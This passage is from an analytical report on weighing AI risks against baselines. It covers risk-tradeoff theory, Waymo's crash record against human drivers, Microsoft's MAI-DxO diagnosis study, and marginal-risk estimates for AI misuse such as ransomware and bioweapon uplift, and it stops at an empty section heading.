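Nineteenth-century surgery shows how harmful it can be to stop at the baseline. Amputation often saved patients from gangrene, but infection afterward killed many of them. In 1870 the surgeon Joseph Lister reported that antiseptics had cut the death rate from such infections after amputation from 45% to 15% at one hospital. Before Lister, a surgeon could truthfully have said that leaving gangrene alone was more dangerous than operating. That comparison justified operating, but it did not justify refusing antiseptics, which English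 surgeons nonetheless resisted for about twenty years.

Risk-superior moves have limits too, because they cost money to develop and a new tradeoff usually appears later. Lister's antiseptics, for example, damaged patients' own tissue, and he spent two decades looking for gentler ones.

### How far to trace side effects

Side effects have further side effects, and nobody can follow them all. Wiener's rule is to minimize the sum of the resources spent analyzing a side effect and the harm from mistakes that would follow from ignoring it. An agency should keep investigating as long as the next piece of analysis is likely to be worth more than the resources it takes.

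Suppose a study of one possible side effect would cost $1 million. The agency thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the study will lead it to change its rule, and that the change would prevent $50 million of harm. The study is then worth 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million on average, so the agency should pay for it. If the chance were 1 in 100, the study would be worth only $500,000, less than it costs, and the agency should skip it.

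Analysis takes time, and the effect of the delay depends on whether the AI system is already in use. If it is, the public remains exposed to the target risk while the regulator studies the rule. If the system needs approval first, as new drugs do, people go without any benefits it might have brought them in the meantime.

Wiener admits that the rule has a flaw. The agency needs to know how much harm the side effect might do before it can decide whether to study it, but the study is supposed to find that out. The agency can start from a rough guess, but then it has to decide how much effort to put into the guess, how much to put into that decision, and so on without end. It also can't assume that remote effects are small, because in a complicated system the fifth consequence in a chain may matter more than the first.

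He gives a practical answer rather than a mathematical one. Shoppers handle the same problem when they decide whether to visit one more store. Agencies could make a quick first estimate of side effects, then do a full study in some cases to learn how well the quick estimates predict the full results. He also wants institutions that can analyze side effects cheaply to make decisions about risk, though he admits that examples are hard to find.

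The rule helps less when the consequences are both remote and disputed, as they often are with AI. An opponent of a safety requirement may argue that it will slow one company, letting a less careful rival take the lead and cause a disaster. A supporter may trace an equally long chain to the opposite conclusion. Wiener's rule can't settle which chain is right, but it gives a reason not to follow one for five links and drop the other after the first. The rule also relies on learning from mistakes, which may be impossible after an existential catastrophe, and Wiener treats such catastrophes as an exception.

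### Where the analysis stops

A dispute about energy in the late 1970s shows how much can depend on the boundary of an analysis, which is the set of consequences it counts. In the spring of 1978, Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, published a report by Herbert Inhaber comparing the dangers of different ways of producing energy. *The Arithmetic of Risk*, which Dobell wrote around 1980, describes the uproar that followed. The board revised the report twice before the end of the year and planned a third revision, but never published it.

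Inhaber counted injuries and illness among workers and the public over the whole life of each energy source, from mining the fuel and building the equipment to dealing with the waste. Coal and oil came out as the most dangerous, mainly because of pollution. Nuclear power came out as fairly safe, even compared with solar and wind, and this result was controversial. Dobell explains that it came partly from the work of manufacturing the solar and wind equipment, but more from the conventional power that Inhaber assumed would be needed as back-up.

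Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that, for a given amount of electricity, running solar panels kills nobody, making them kills two people, and the coal plant that takes over at night kills ten, while nuclear power kills four people in all. With these same estimates, solar kills half as many people as nuclear if the analyst counts only the panels and their manufacture, but three times as many if the analyst also counts the coal plant.

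Dobell declined to judge who was right. The better boundary depends on the decision the comparison is for. If a country plans to build solar panels with a new coal plant as backup, the deaths from the coal plant belong in the total. If the coal plant is already running and the panels would let it burn less coal, the panels should get credit for the deaths they prevent. If the country could use a hydroelectric dam as backup, solar with coal and solar with hydro are separate options, each with its own total.

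AI comparisons depend on boundaries in the same way. An analyst weighing the harm from a chatbot could count only harm to its users, or also harm to people who breathe the exhaust from the power plants that supply its data centers. Either choice may be reasonable for some purpose, but the analyst has to make the same choice for the alternative, such as human advisers. Counting pollution from the chatbot's power plants but not from the advisers' commutes would bias the result, even if the commutes added little harm.

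SRM360, a website about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, describes three levels of analysis for that technology, using a scheme that Wiener helped develop. A narrow analysis considers only the dangers of reflecting sunlight. A simple comparison weighs those dangers against the dangers of climate change without the technology, holding everything else equal. A comprehensive analysis also considers indirect effects, who gains and who loses, and other options such as cutting emissions. Most of the baseline arguments about AI in this report are simple comparisons. They improve on the narrow view that a system is unacceptable because it is dangerous, but they still assume that many things will stay the same when the decision might change them.

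### Does the method favor opponents of regulation?

Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz made the best-known criticism of the method in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002). They argued that the method's supporters count the unintended harms of regulation but leave out the unintended benefits, which makes regulation look worse than it is. For instance, stricter limits on carbon monoxide from car exhausts were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who looks only for countervailing risks would miss that benefit.

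According to Rascoff and Revesz, the method developed alongside two American campaigns against regulation, one after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the other after the Republicans won Congress in 1994. Judges and scholars with quite different politics later adopted it without correcting the bias this omission created. Supporters' favorite comparison was to medicine, which should have alerted them to the problem, because drugs can have unexpected benefits as well as harmful side effects. Aspirin began as a painkiller and is now also used to prevent heart attacks. Even thalidomide, which was withdrawn in 1961 after it caused birth defects, won American approval in 1998 as a treatment for a complication of leprosy.

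Rascoff and Revesz concede that Graham and Wiener, unlike the method's other advocates, mentioned side benefits. But Graham and Wiener also argued that side benefits would be rarer than side harms. In their account, an organized group presses a regulator to remove a risk, and the regulator lets a new risk fall on people who are not represented in the decision. No similar pressure produces side benefits, and a regulator who noticed one might remove it or ask the beneficiaries for political support in return.

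Rascoff and Revesz find this argument weak. Several groups usually fight over a rule, so fewer people go unheard than the argument requires. A group that wants a rule also has good reason to look for side benefits, because the people who would enjoy them are potential allies. Regulators often can't trim those benefits, and would rarely gain anything by doing so. The argument also covers only risks that move to different people, which make up two of the four types. These objections convincingly rebut the claim that side benefits are generally rarer than side risks. They don't show that the two are equally common, and nobody seems to have counted how often each occurs.

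Some evidence suggests that side harms are less common than the method's examples imply. Whipple's 1985 article *Redistributing Risk*, which anticipated much of the method, acknowledged that many and perhaps most safety measures work without any obvious shift in risk. In *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) examined numerous supposed tradeoffs and asked how regulators could have avoided them. They concluded that such tradeoffs are not a reasonable argument against taking precautions under uncertainty, but that decision-makers should always consider them and try to reduce them.

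Wiener's reply is that a full analysis includes both. In 2020, without naming the 2002 article, he wrote that *Risk vs. Risk* had already called for counting side benefits along with side harms. His 1998 article also called for studies of all the outcomes of regulation, good and bad. Yet the formula in that article, ΔTR − ΔCR, has no term for side benefits, so an analyst who followed it to the letter would make exactly the mistake that Rascoff and Revesz describe. The repair is simple. With ΔAB for the ancillary benefits, the quantity to maximize becomes:

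ΔTR + ΔAB − ΔCR − other costs

Including side benefits can change the result of the comparison. In *Co-benefits and regulatory impact analysis*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues studied every major rule the US Environmental Protection Agency issued under the Clean Air Act from 1997 to 2019. For nearly half of the rules, side benefits determined whether the measured benefits exceeded the costs. The most important side benefits came from reducing fine particles, which many of the rules did not mainly target.

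Critics think counting side benefits makes it too easy to justify a rule. A speaker in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Re-Considering Co-Benefits in Environmental Regulation* gives the example of an Obama-era rule on mercury from power plants. The measurable benefits of lower mercury were only $4 million to $6 million a year, while compliance cost about $9.6 billion. The speaker objects that regulators can count a side benefit no matter how remote it is from the rule's purpose or how cheaply they could have achieved it another way.

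The complaint about remoteness is weak, because a life saved by cleaner air counts just as much if the rule was aimed at mercury. The complaint about cheaper ways is much stronger. If a rule aimed directly at fine particles would bring the same benefit for less money, it belongs on the list of options and may be better than the mercury rule. The same reasoning can also support regulation. When a safety rule has a harmful side effect that somebody could cheaply prevent, analysts should evaluate the rule together with the remedy. For example, requiring AI companies to guard their models against theft might slow down outside researchers, but it might also keep customers' data safer. An opponent who counts the first effect should also count the second, and should ask whether secure access for researchers would remove most of the harm.

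## When human performance is the right standard: driving and diagnosis

When a driverless taxi and a human driver could each take the same passenger on the same trip, "it does better than people" can be a very good argument for letting the machine drive. The argument is sound when five conditions hold:

1. The machine replaces the human act instead of adding to it.
2. The tasks and conditions match. A car that has only driven in mild weather may still be worse than people on an icy road.
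3. The comparison counts the same harms on both sides. If a company logs every scrape and drivers report only wrecks, the machine will look worse than it is.
4. The human in the comparison is the one who would otherwise act. A machine that beats a medical student may be no use to a patient who would have seen a specialist.
5. Use does not grow enough to cancel the gain. A machine that does half as much harm per trip does just as much in total if people take twice as many trips.

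A somewhat imperfect comparison can still be useful when the difference is large. If a machine seems to do 80% less harm than people, the human and machine cases would have to be very badly matched to reverse the result, while a 5% difference could disappear with one change of method.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Average human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about 180. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo.

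The size of the gap depends a good deal on the city:

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers: injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's rate changes fairly little from place to place, while the human rate more than triples. The percentage therefore depends at least as much on how dangerous human driving is in a city as on how well Waymo's cars drive there, so it would be a mistake to expect 82% in a town with very safe roads.

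The overall reduction in injury crashes has held steady as the service has grown. Waymo reported an 82% reduction at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same at 220 million, after adding Atlanta. The reduction in serious crashes rose slightly, from 92% at 170 million miles to 94% at 220 million and 95% at 271 million.

Waymo's cars do best where human drivers misjudge or fail to look. The company counts 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93. The cars have only 48% fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers would, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, another driver probably hit the Waymo, since the company counts every crash regardless of fault.

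A company's account of its own safety needs an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, provided one for Waymo in July 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same places, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

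For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, including those that only damage property, the reduction was smaller, at 68%. It was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the low San Francisco figure may come from inconsistencies about which crashes count as reportable.

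These results apply to Waymo, not to driverless cars in general. Companies must report crashes to the federal government but not mileage, which only Waymo discloses voluntarily. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Cruise, a former rival, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company without mileage data.

### Making the two sides comparable

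Comparing Waymo's raw crash counts with those of human drivers would be very unfair to Waymo. For years, federal rules required companies to log trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers don't report about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes, partly to keep their insurance premiums down. To correct for this, IIHS read the companies' reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, only 22% met that standard.

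Waymo starts instead from police records of human crashes and adjusts them in several ways:

- It uses only the counties where its taxis operate, only passenger vehicles, and only surface streets, leaving out freeways.
- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.
- It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police.
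- It counts crashed vehicles and not crashes. Two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other have one crash in 200 miles between them, but each driver has crashed after 100. Counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The correction for unreported injuries matters most, because it comes from a national estimate that may not fit each city. Without it, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The reductions in serious injuries (95%) and airbag deployments (82%) were calculated without such a correction.

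Waymo's reduction in airbag deployments is just as large as its reduction in injuries, so the drop in injuries isn't just due to empty cars. A Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers its injury count without making it a better driver. But its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

Some differences remain. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo cannot adjust for the hour because the public mileage data are annual averages. None of its main cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The comparison therefore helps with decisions about adding taxis in similar cities, but it is much weaker evidence about safety on mountain roads in winter.

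It also leaves out harm without a collision. During a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes. The Verge Today (2026) points out that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report. Human drivers block ambulances too, so a fair comparison would need a rate for both, and neither rate exists. It would take a great many fatal delays to outweigh 55 fewer serious crashes, but a city has good reason to start counting the delays.

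### Why deaths take longer to settle

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 271.3 million miles of average driving would result in about 3.3 deaths. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

With numbers this small, luck plays a large part. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If the expected number is m, the probability of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, and the probability of seeing exactly one is m × e⁻ᵐ. For m = 3.3, these are about 4% and 12%, so a fleet no safer than average would have a 4% chance of driving all those miles without a death and a 16% chance of having one or none. Zero deaths would only just meet the usual 5% standard for evidence that the fleet is safer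 than average, and a single death would make the result inconclusive.

Injuries are different because human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes. Chance rarely shifts a count that large by more than about 6%, so it can't explain a drop to 180.

About three times the present mileage would probably be enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. In 830 million miles, average drivers would cause about 10 deaths, and cars that were 80% safer would cause about 2. Until then, serious injuries are the best guide. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation is the company's own, and it tests only the kinds of fatal crashes that people already cause. It would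 not reveal a new kind of fault, perhaps one shared by every car in the fleet.

### What the taxis replace

The safety gain shrinks if some passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, because their trips add miles of driving, even if those miles are fairly safe.

Waymo's injury rate is 18% of the human rate, so 1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6 miles of its driving cause as many injury crashes as one mile of human driving. Total injuries would rise only if Waymo drove more than 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced. Waymo puts the break-even point at an 80% increase in overall driving, which makes its case look weaker than it is.

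Suppose a passenger would have driven 5 miles, and the taxi travels 3 miles empty to reach the pickup point. The taxi's 8 miles carry the risk of about 1.4 ordinary miles, so the trip is still much safer for everyone on the road. The result reverses only in a rather extreme case. If just one Waymo mile in ten replaced human driving, and the rest replaced bus rides and walking or were trips nobody would otherwise have made, 10 Waymo miles would carry the risk of 1.8 ordinary miles and replace only one. Even then, the new trips would have some value to the people taking them.

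### Which human driver?

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, asleep or texting. That comparison is right for estimating the service's effect on injuries in a city, if it replaces a cross-section of the city's driving. It may not be right for a sober passenger deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sober drivers have 1 crash per million miles, drunk drivers have 10, and drunk drivers do 5% of the driving. The average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. A machine that is 20% safer than average has 1.16 crashes per million miles, 16% more than a sober driver. If only sober people switched to it, crashes would go up.

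Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. A self-driving vehicle could meet the second requirement by outperforming drunk drivers and still fail the first.

A careful driver's crash rate is harder to measure than an average driver's. Police records may show that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so there is no rate to compare with. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger when it tests how its software avoids collisions, and says that estimating a crash rate for this driver is difficult for the same reason.

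It does have results for a related comparison, with people in newer cars. Over 25 million miles, its taxis led to 92% fewer insurance claims for injuries than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so better equipment explains very little of the gap. Automatic emergency braking would also close only a small part of it. The technology prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so fitting it to every human-driven car would prevent roughly an eighth of the total.

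Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set a different standard in 2017. It said that licensing these systems is justifiable only if they promise at least to reduce harm compared with human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. The commission also recognized that total harm can fall while some people become worse off, and said that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

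On the present figures, Waymo does well by that rule. Ms Smith, a pedestrian who never ordered a taxi, runs a much lower risk from a Waymo than from an ordinary car. Injury crashes are down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The 82% overall reduction would have been much harder to defend if it had come from protecting passengers at the expense of pedestrians.

Meeting any of these standards does not by itself make a system safe enough. Waymo says its crash comparison does not establish a reasonable level of safety, and it uses a separate review to decide whether to put a new version of its software on the road. A city can accept the comparison with human drivers and still ask why crashes keep happening at a particular junction.

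### Deploying early or waiting

A regulator who accepts that driverless cars will eventually be safer must decide how safe they should be before they go on sale. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modeled two policies: allowing the cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average driver, or waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They ran the model under many assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve.

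Allowing self-driving cars early saved more lives than waiting over the first 15 years in nearly all cases. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

Deploying early can save more lives than waiting, mostly because the lives saved each year add up. Suppose two countries each have 40,000 road deaths a year. One lets cars that are 10% safer do a fifth of its driving, while the other waits. The first country saves 40,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 800 lives a year, or 8,000 over ten years. If both countries then get the same excellent cars at the same time, the one that waited never makes up the difference. It could catch up only if waiting made the later cars better or made people more willing to use them.

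In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. Cruise's average crash rate did not prevent this. If one such accident can set back an industry, releasing a weak product early could lead to more deaths later than it prevents now.

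A company can also deploy gradually, which reduces both the risk of deploying too early and the risk of deploying too late. Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 and added cities one by one, so it gathered evidence on a small scale before exposing more people. This is close to a risk-superior move, because passengers start to benefit while the effects of mistakes stay local.

Waymo cites RAND's model in reply to people who want it to wait until the technology is perfect. That debate is now partly moot for Waymo, because the 82% cut in injury crashes it reports lies between the two levels that RAND treated as nearly perfect. The case for accepting a small improvement now matters more for companies that are still far behind, which have not published their mileage.

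### Why people ask for more than a small improvement

In surveys and experiments, people don't accept a machine that is 10% better than a human driver. Peng Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that people they surveyed in China wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human drivers before they would tolerate them, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people and also found that people demand a very high level of safety. They traced this to people's distrust of algorithms and to most people's belief that they drive better than average.

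Most people can't be better drivers than the median, so many who think they are must be wrong. But it can be reasonable for a driver to believe they are safer than average. In the invented example above, 95% of the driving is safer than average because a few drunk drivers raise the average risk so much. A careful driver who refuses a machine that is slightly better than average may be making a good decision.

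Part of the demand may also reflect a desire for control, as Starr's work on voluntary risks suggests, since a passenger in a driverless car isn't driving. Wanting control can be a reason to stay out of the car, but it is a weaker reason to stop other people from riding in one, especially when the pedestrians they pass would be safer.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

A result in medicine looks equally strong. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), and presented it in Microsoft AI's post *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system uses language models to imitate a panel of doctors who discuss a case, decide what to ask or test next, and settle on a diagnosis when they are sure enough.

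Most earlier tests gave a model a neat summary of the patient and a list of possible answers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on the same system by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, introduced a harder test based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system and the doctors both begin with very little information, and a second language model reveals a symptom or a test result only when asked for it. Every medical test has an estimated price, so ordering all of them is possible but expensive.

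EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results for these cases and for a second set of more typical ones from emergency departments:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | – |

The third column answers an objection from *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025), which criticized the first version of the study for denying physicians their textbooks and colleagues. Microsoft has since let physicians use textbooks and the internet, and their score rose by 14 points. The objection was fair, but the increase accounts for less than a quarter of the original 61-point gap. The physicians still could not consult colleagues.

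### What simulated cases can show

The simulation matches the task well in one respect, because the system and the doctors face the same cases under much the same rules. It is good evidence that MAI-DxO can choose useful questions and tests, and draw the right conclusion from the answers. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, a Reuters report, adds that the tests the system chose cost less than those the doctors chose.

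But the gatekeeper gives clear answers to clear questions. Real patients forget things, feel embarrassed or describe pain badly, and a doctor may learn more from how someone walks into the room. The journal cases are also unrepresentative, because journals publish cases with surprising diagnoses. A system that favors rare diseases would do well on them but might send healthy people for needless biopsies in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases, where the gap is 33 points rather than 47, are therefore better evidence for most decisions about hospital care.

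Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) notes that a fever in an emergency room could be flu or sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. Suppose 95 of 100 feverish patients have flu and 5 have sepsis. A doctor who always says "flu" is right 95% of the time but misses every case of sepsis. A doctor who catches all five cases and wrongly suspects sepsis in 15 other patients is right only 85% of the time but is much safer. Nobody could convert a score of 80% against 47% into expected harm without knowing what each side missed.

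Two other results from 2026 suggest some caution about the size of the lead. Semafor reported on a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) identifies the model as o1, which was already old by then, and says that the study included real emergency cases. The gap may be narrower because the model was weaker, the cases were different, or both. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a third study, in which models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider before reaching it, a list that helps doctors avoid overlooking conditions such as sepsis.

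### Which doctor?

The physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists working alone. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that they were not specialists working together on difficult cases. A patient whose disease is unusual enough to appear in the *New England Journal of Medicine* would usually see several specialists, and human doctors eventually made the diagnoses that the study used as its answer key. A baseline of 36% is therefore too low for a patient at a large teaching hospital.

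For other patients, the standard may be too high. Someone who lives hours from the nearest specialist may have only a general practitioner, and someone on a long waiting list may have nobody for now. It hardly matters to either of them whether MAI-DxO beats a panel of professors. The same score can therefore be enough to justify using the system in one place without settling the question in another.

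Hospitals are also unlikely to replace the doctor at first. They will be choosing between a doctor alone and a doctor with the system, and neither score in the study measures how well a doctor does with the system. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, the system diagnoses 80 correctly, the doctor diagnoses 50 correctly, and 40 of these are patients they both get right. A doctor who always knew which to believe would diagnose 90 correctly. But a doctor who followed the system in only half of their disagreements would diagnose 40 + 20 + 5 = 65 correctly, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the system alone. Doctors could also come to accept the system's mistakes along with its correct diagnoses.

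Wider use could reduce harm or increase it. Cheap second opinions would reach people who now get none, but would also lead healthy people to ask for tests that carry their own risks. A study that counts correct answers per case can't detect either effect.

Microsoft plans to test the system next at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. KSL reports that the system will assess how urgently patients in the emergency waiting room need care, and EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. The test would use real patients instead of the gatekeeper, but it would still compare the system's opinions with physicians' opinions, and both can be wrong about the same patient. To learn whether patients do better with the system, a hospital would have to randomly assign them to doctors who use it or doctors who don't, then compare deaths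 and complications. Waymo's evidence is stronger because it already measures injuries.

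## Counting only the harm a new AI model adds

Unlike a driverless taxi, a chatbot that helps somebody write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) replaces nobody, because the criminal is still there and now has help. So for misuse, the useful measure is marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Without the new model, people can still turn to search engines, textbooks, corrupt experts and every other AI model available to them. Comparing the world with the model to the world without it meets Hansson's condition, because releasing the model and withholding it are alternatives in one decision. Koessler and colleagues add that analysts should state the difference in absolute terms, since 5% more fatal heart attacks would mean a great many extra deaths, while 5% more fatal shark attacks would mean hardly any.

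### The steps of an assessment

The usual method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They designed it for open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. It has six steps, and one of their two worked cases is sexual images of real people, made without their consent:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Here they are mostly individuals and online groups who target people they know or public figures.
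2. Describe the harm that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced over 100,000 such images of women.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of added harm. Users can adapt open models to depict a particular person, which takes far less skill than Photoshop, and there are already real victims.
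5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition. Nobody can recall image models that run on a phone, but platforms can crack down on versions tailored to this use.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The images may simply move to smaller or encrypted services.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They judged the added risk low in their other case, software that automatically searches for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

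That second judgment assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense, and it needs checking again. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed fewer than two steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview is not an open model, so its result doesn't refute the 2024 judgment, but it makes that judgment a poor guide to the next open release.

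Few studies have followed all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven they examined. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. It also notes that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm an open model will do, because other people can later train away its protections. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method covers only known kinds of harm and does not weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough on its own for deciding whether to release a model.

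### A worked example from cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues turn the comparison into arithmetic. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

One estimate assumes that, without AI, criminals make 50,000 ransomware attempts on large companies a year, succeed in half of them and cause $4 million of harm with each success, for a total of $100 billion. If anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the estimate assumes criminals would make another 5,000 attempts and succeed in 60% of them, adding 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion of harm. Across ten kinds of attack, the baseline is $500 billion a year and the model adds $67.9 billion.

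Most of these inputs are the researchers' own illustrative guesses. The $500 billion comes from outside research, which gives a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The calculation also leaves out any harm AI prevents by helping defenders. Almost three-quarters of the added harm comes from common scams and simple malware, where Anterola and colleagues think AI defenses are most mature. If those defenses prevented 75% of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

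The estimate is also too low because it applies the 60% success rate only to the 5,000 extra attempts, which assumes that existing criminals would not use the model. If they did, and their success rate also rose to 60%, the added harm from ransomware alone would be 55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million − $100 billion = $32 billion.

The result also depends heavily on who gets access:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
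|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights free to download | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |

The differences between the rows are also based on guesses. Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim, that unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, even with the lowest baseline. They chose $1 billion as a rough benchmark because a California law uses it to define a catastrophic incident.

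Nobody can yet do the same calculation for biological weapons, because sophisticated attacks have been so rare in modern times that there is no baseline to measure. Researchers instead compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. A 2024 RAND Corporation study found no significant difference between the attack plans the two groups produced. In Anthropic's later trials, Claude Opus 4 raised scores on written laboratory protocols to 1.82 times the comparison level and Opus 4.5 to 1.97 times, just short of the doubling the company had set in advance as a warning sign. The trials were small, and the later Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful.

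Even with a better plan, an attack can remain very unlikely to succeed. Suppose somebody has a 40% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out the physical work, for an overall chance of 0.04%. A model that doubles the chance of planning correctly raises the overall chance to 0.08%. If the attack would kill a million people, that small increase adds 400 expected deaths per attempt.

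### When the baseline moves

Every marginal risk depends on what the analyst puts in the world without the model. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the harm from weaker models, and subtracting those figures shows how far the answer for a Mythos-level model can change:

| Compared with | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| No AI | $67.9 billion |
| A model that never completes the simulated attack | $18.0 billion |
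| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in 2 of 10 attempts | $12.0 billion |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, calls the first kind of baseline "pre-AI" and the other "post-AI". It finds that developers don't consistently specify which one they use. The main danger it describes is that each model can look safe against a post-AI baseline while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

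Suppose some crime kills 100 people a year, and each new AI model raises the current toll by 10%. The toll is 110 after the first release and 121 after the second. After ten releases it is 100 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 259, although no developer reported an increase of more than 10%. The tenth release adds about 24 deaths a year, so reporting deaths instead of percentages would at least show that each increase is larger than the last.

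This is a warning about how companies count harm, not a prediction that the total will rise. Some releases may add no harm, and better defenses could reduce the total between releases. But a company that compares each model only with the last one has no way of noticing if harm is accumulating instead.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, make the same objection. They think comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but warn that relying on existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially. They are most concerned about open models. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not weights that people have already downloaded. Each open release therefore permanently raises the baseline for the next, which they call a "slippery slope, and bad risk management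 policy".

They also argue, sensibly, that evaluators should be able to detect a small increase in a model's abilities, such as 10% on a measure like accuracy, without declaring it intolerable. It is reasonable to tolerate one such increase, but not one at every release unless somebody tracks the total. For weapons, their recommended threshold therefore compares a model with scientific literature, technical manuals and internet archives, but not with other AI models.

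### Clauses about other companies' models

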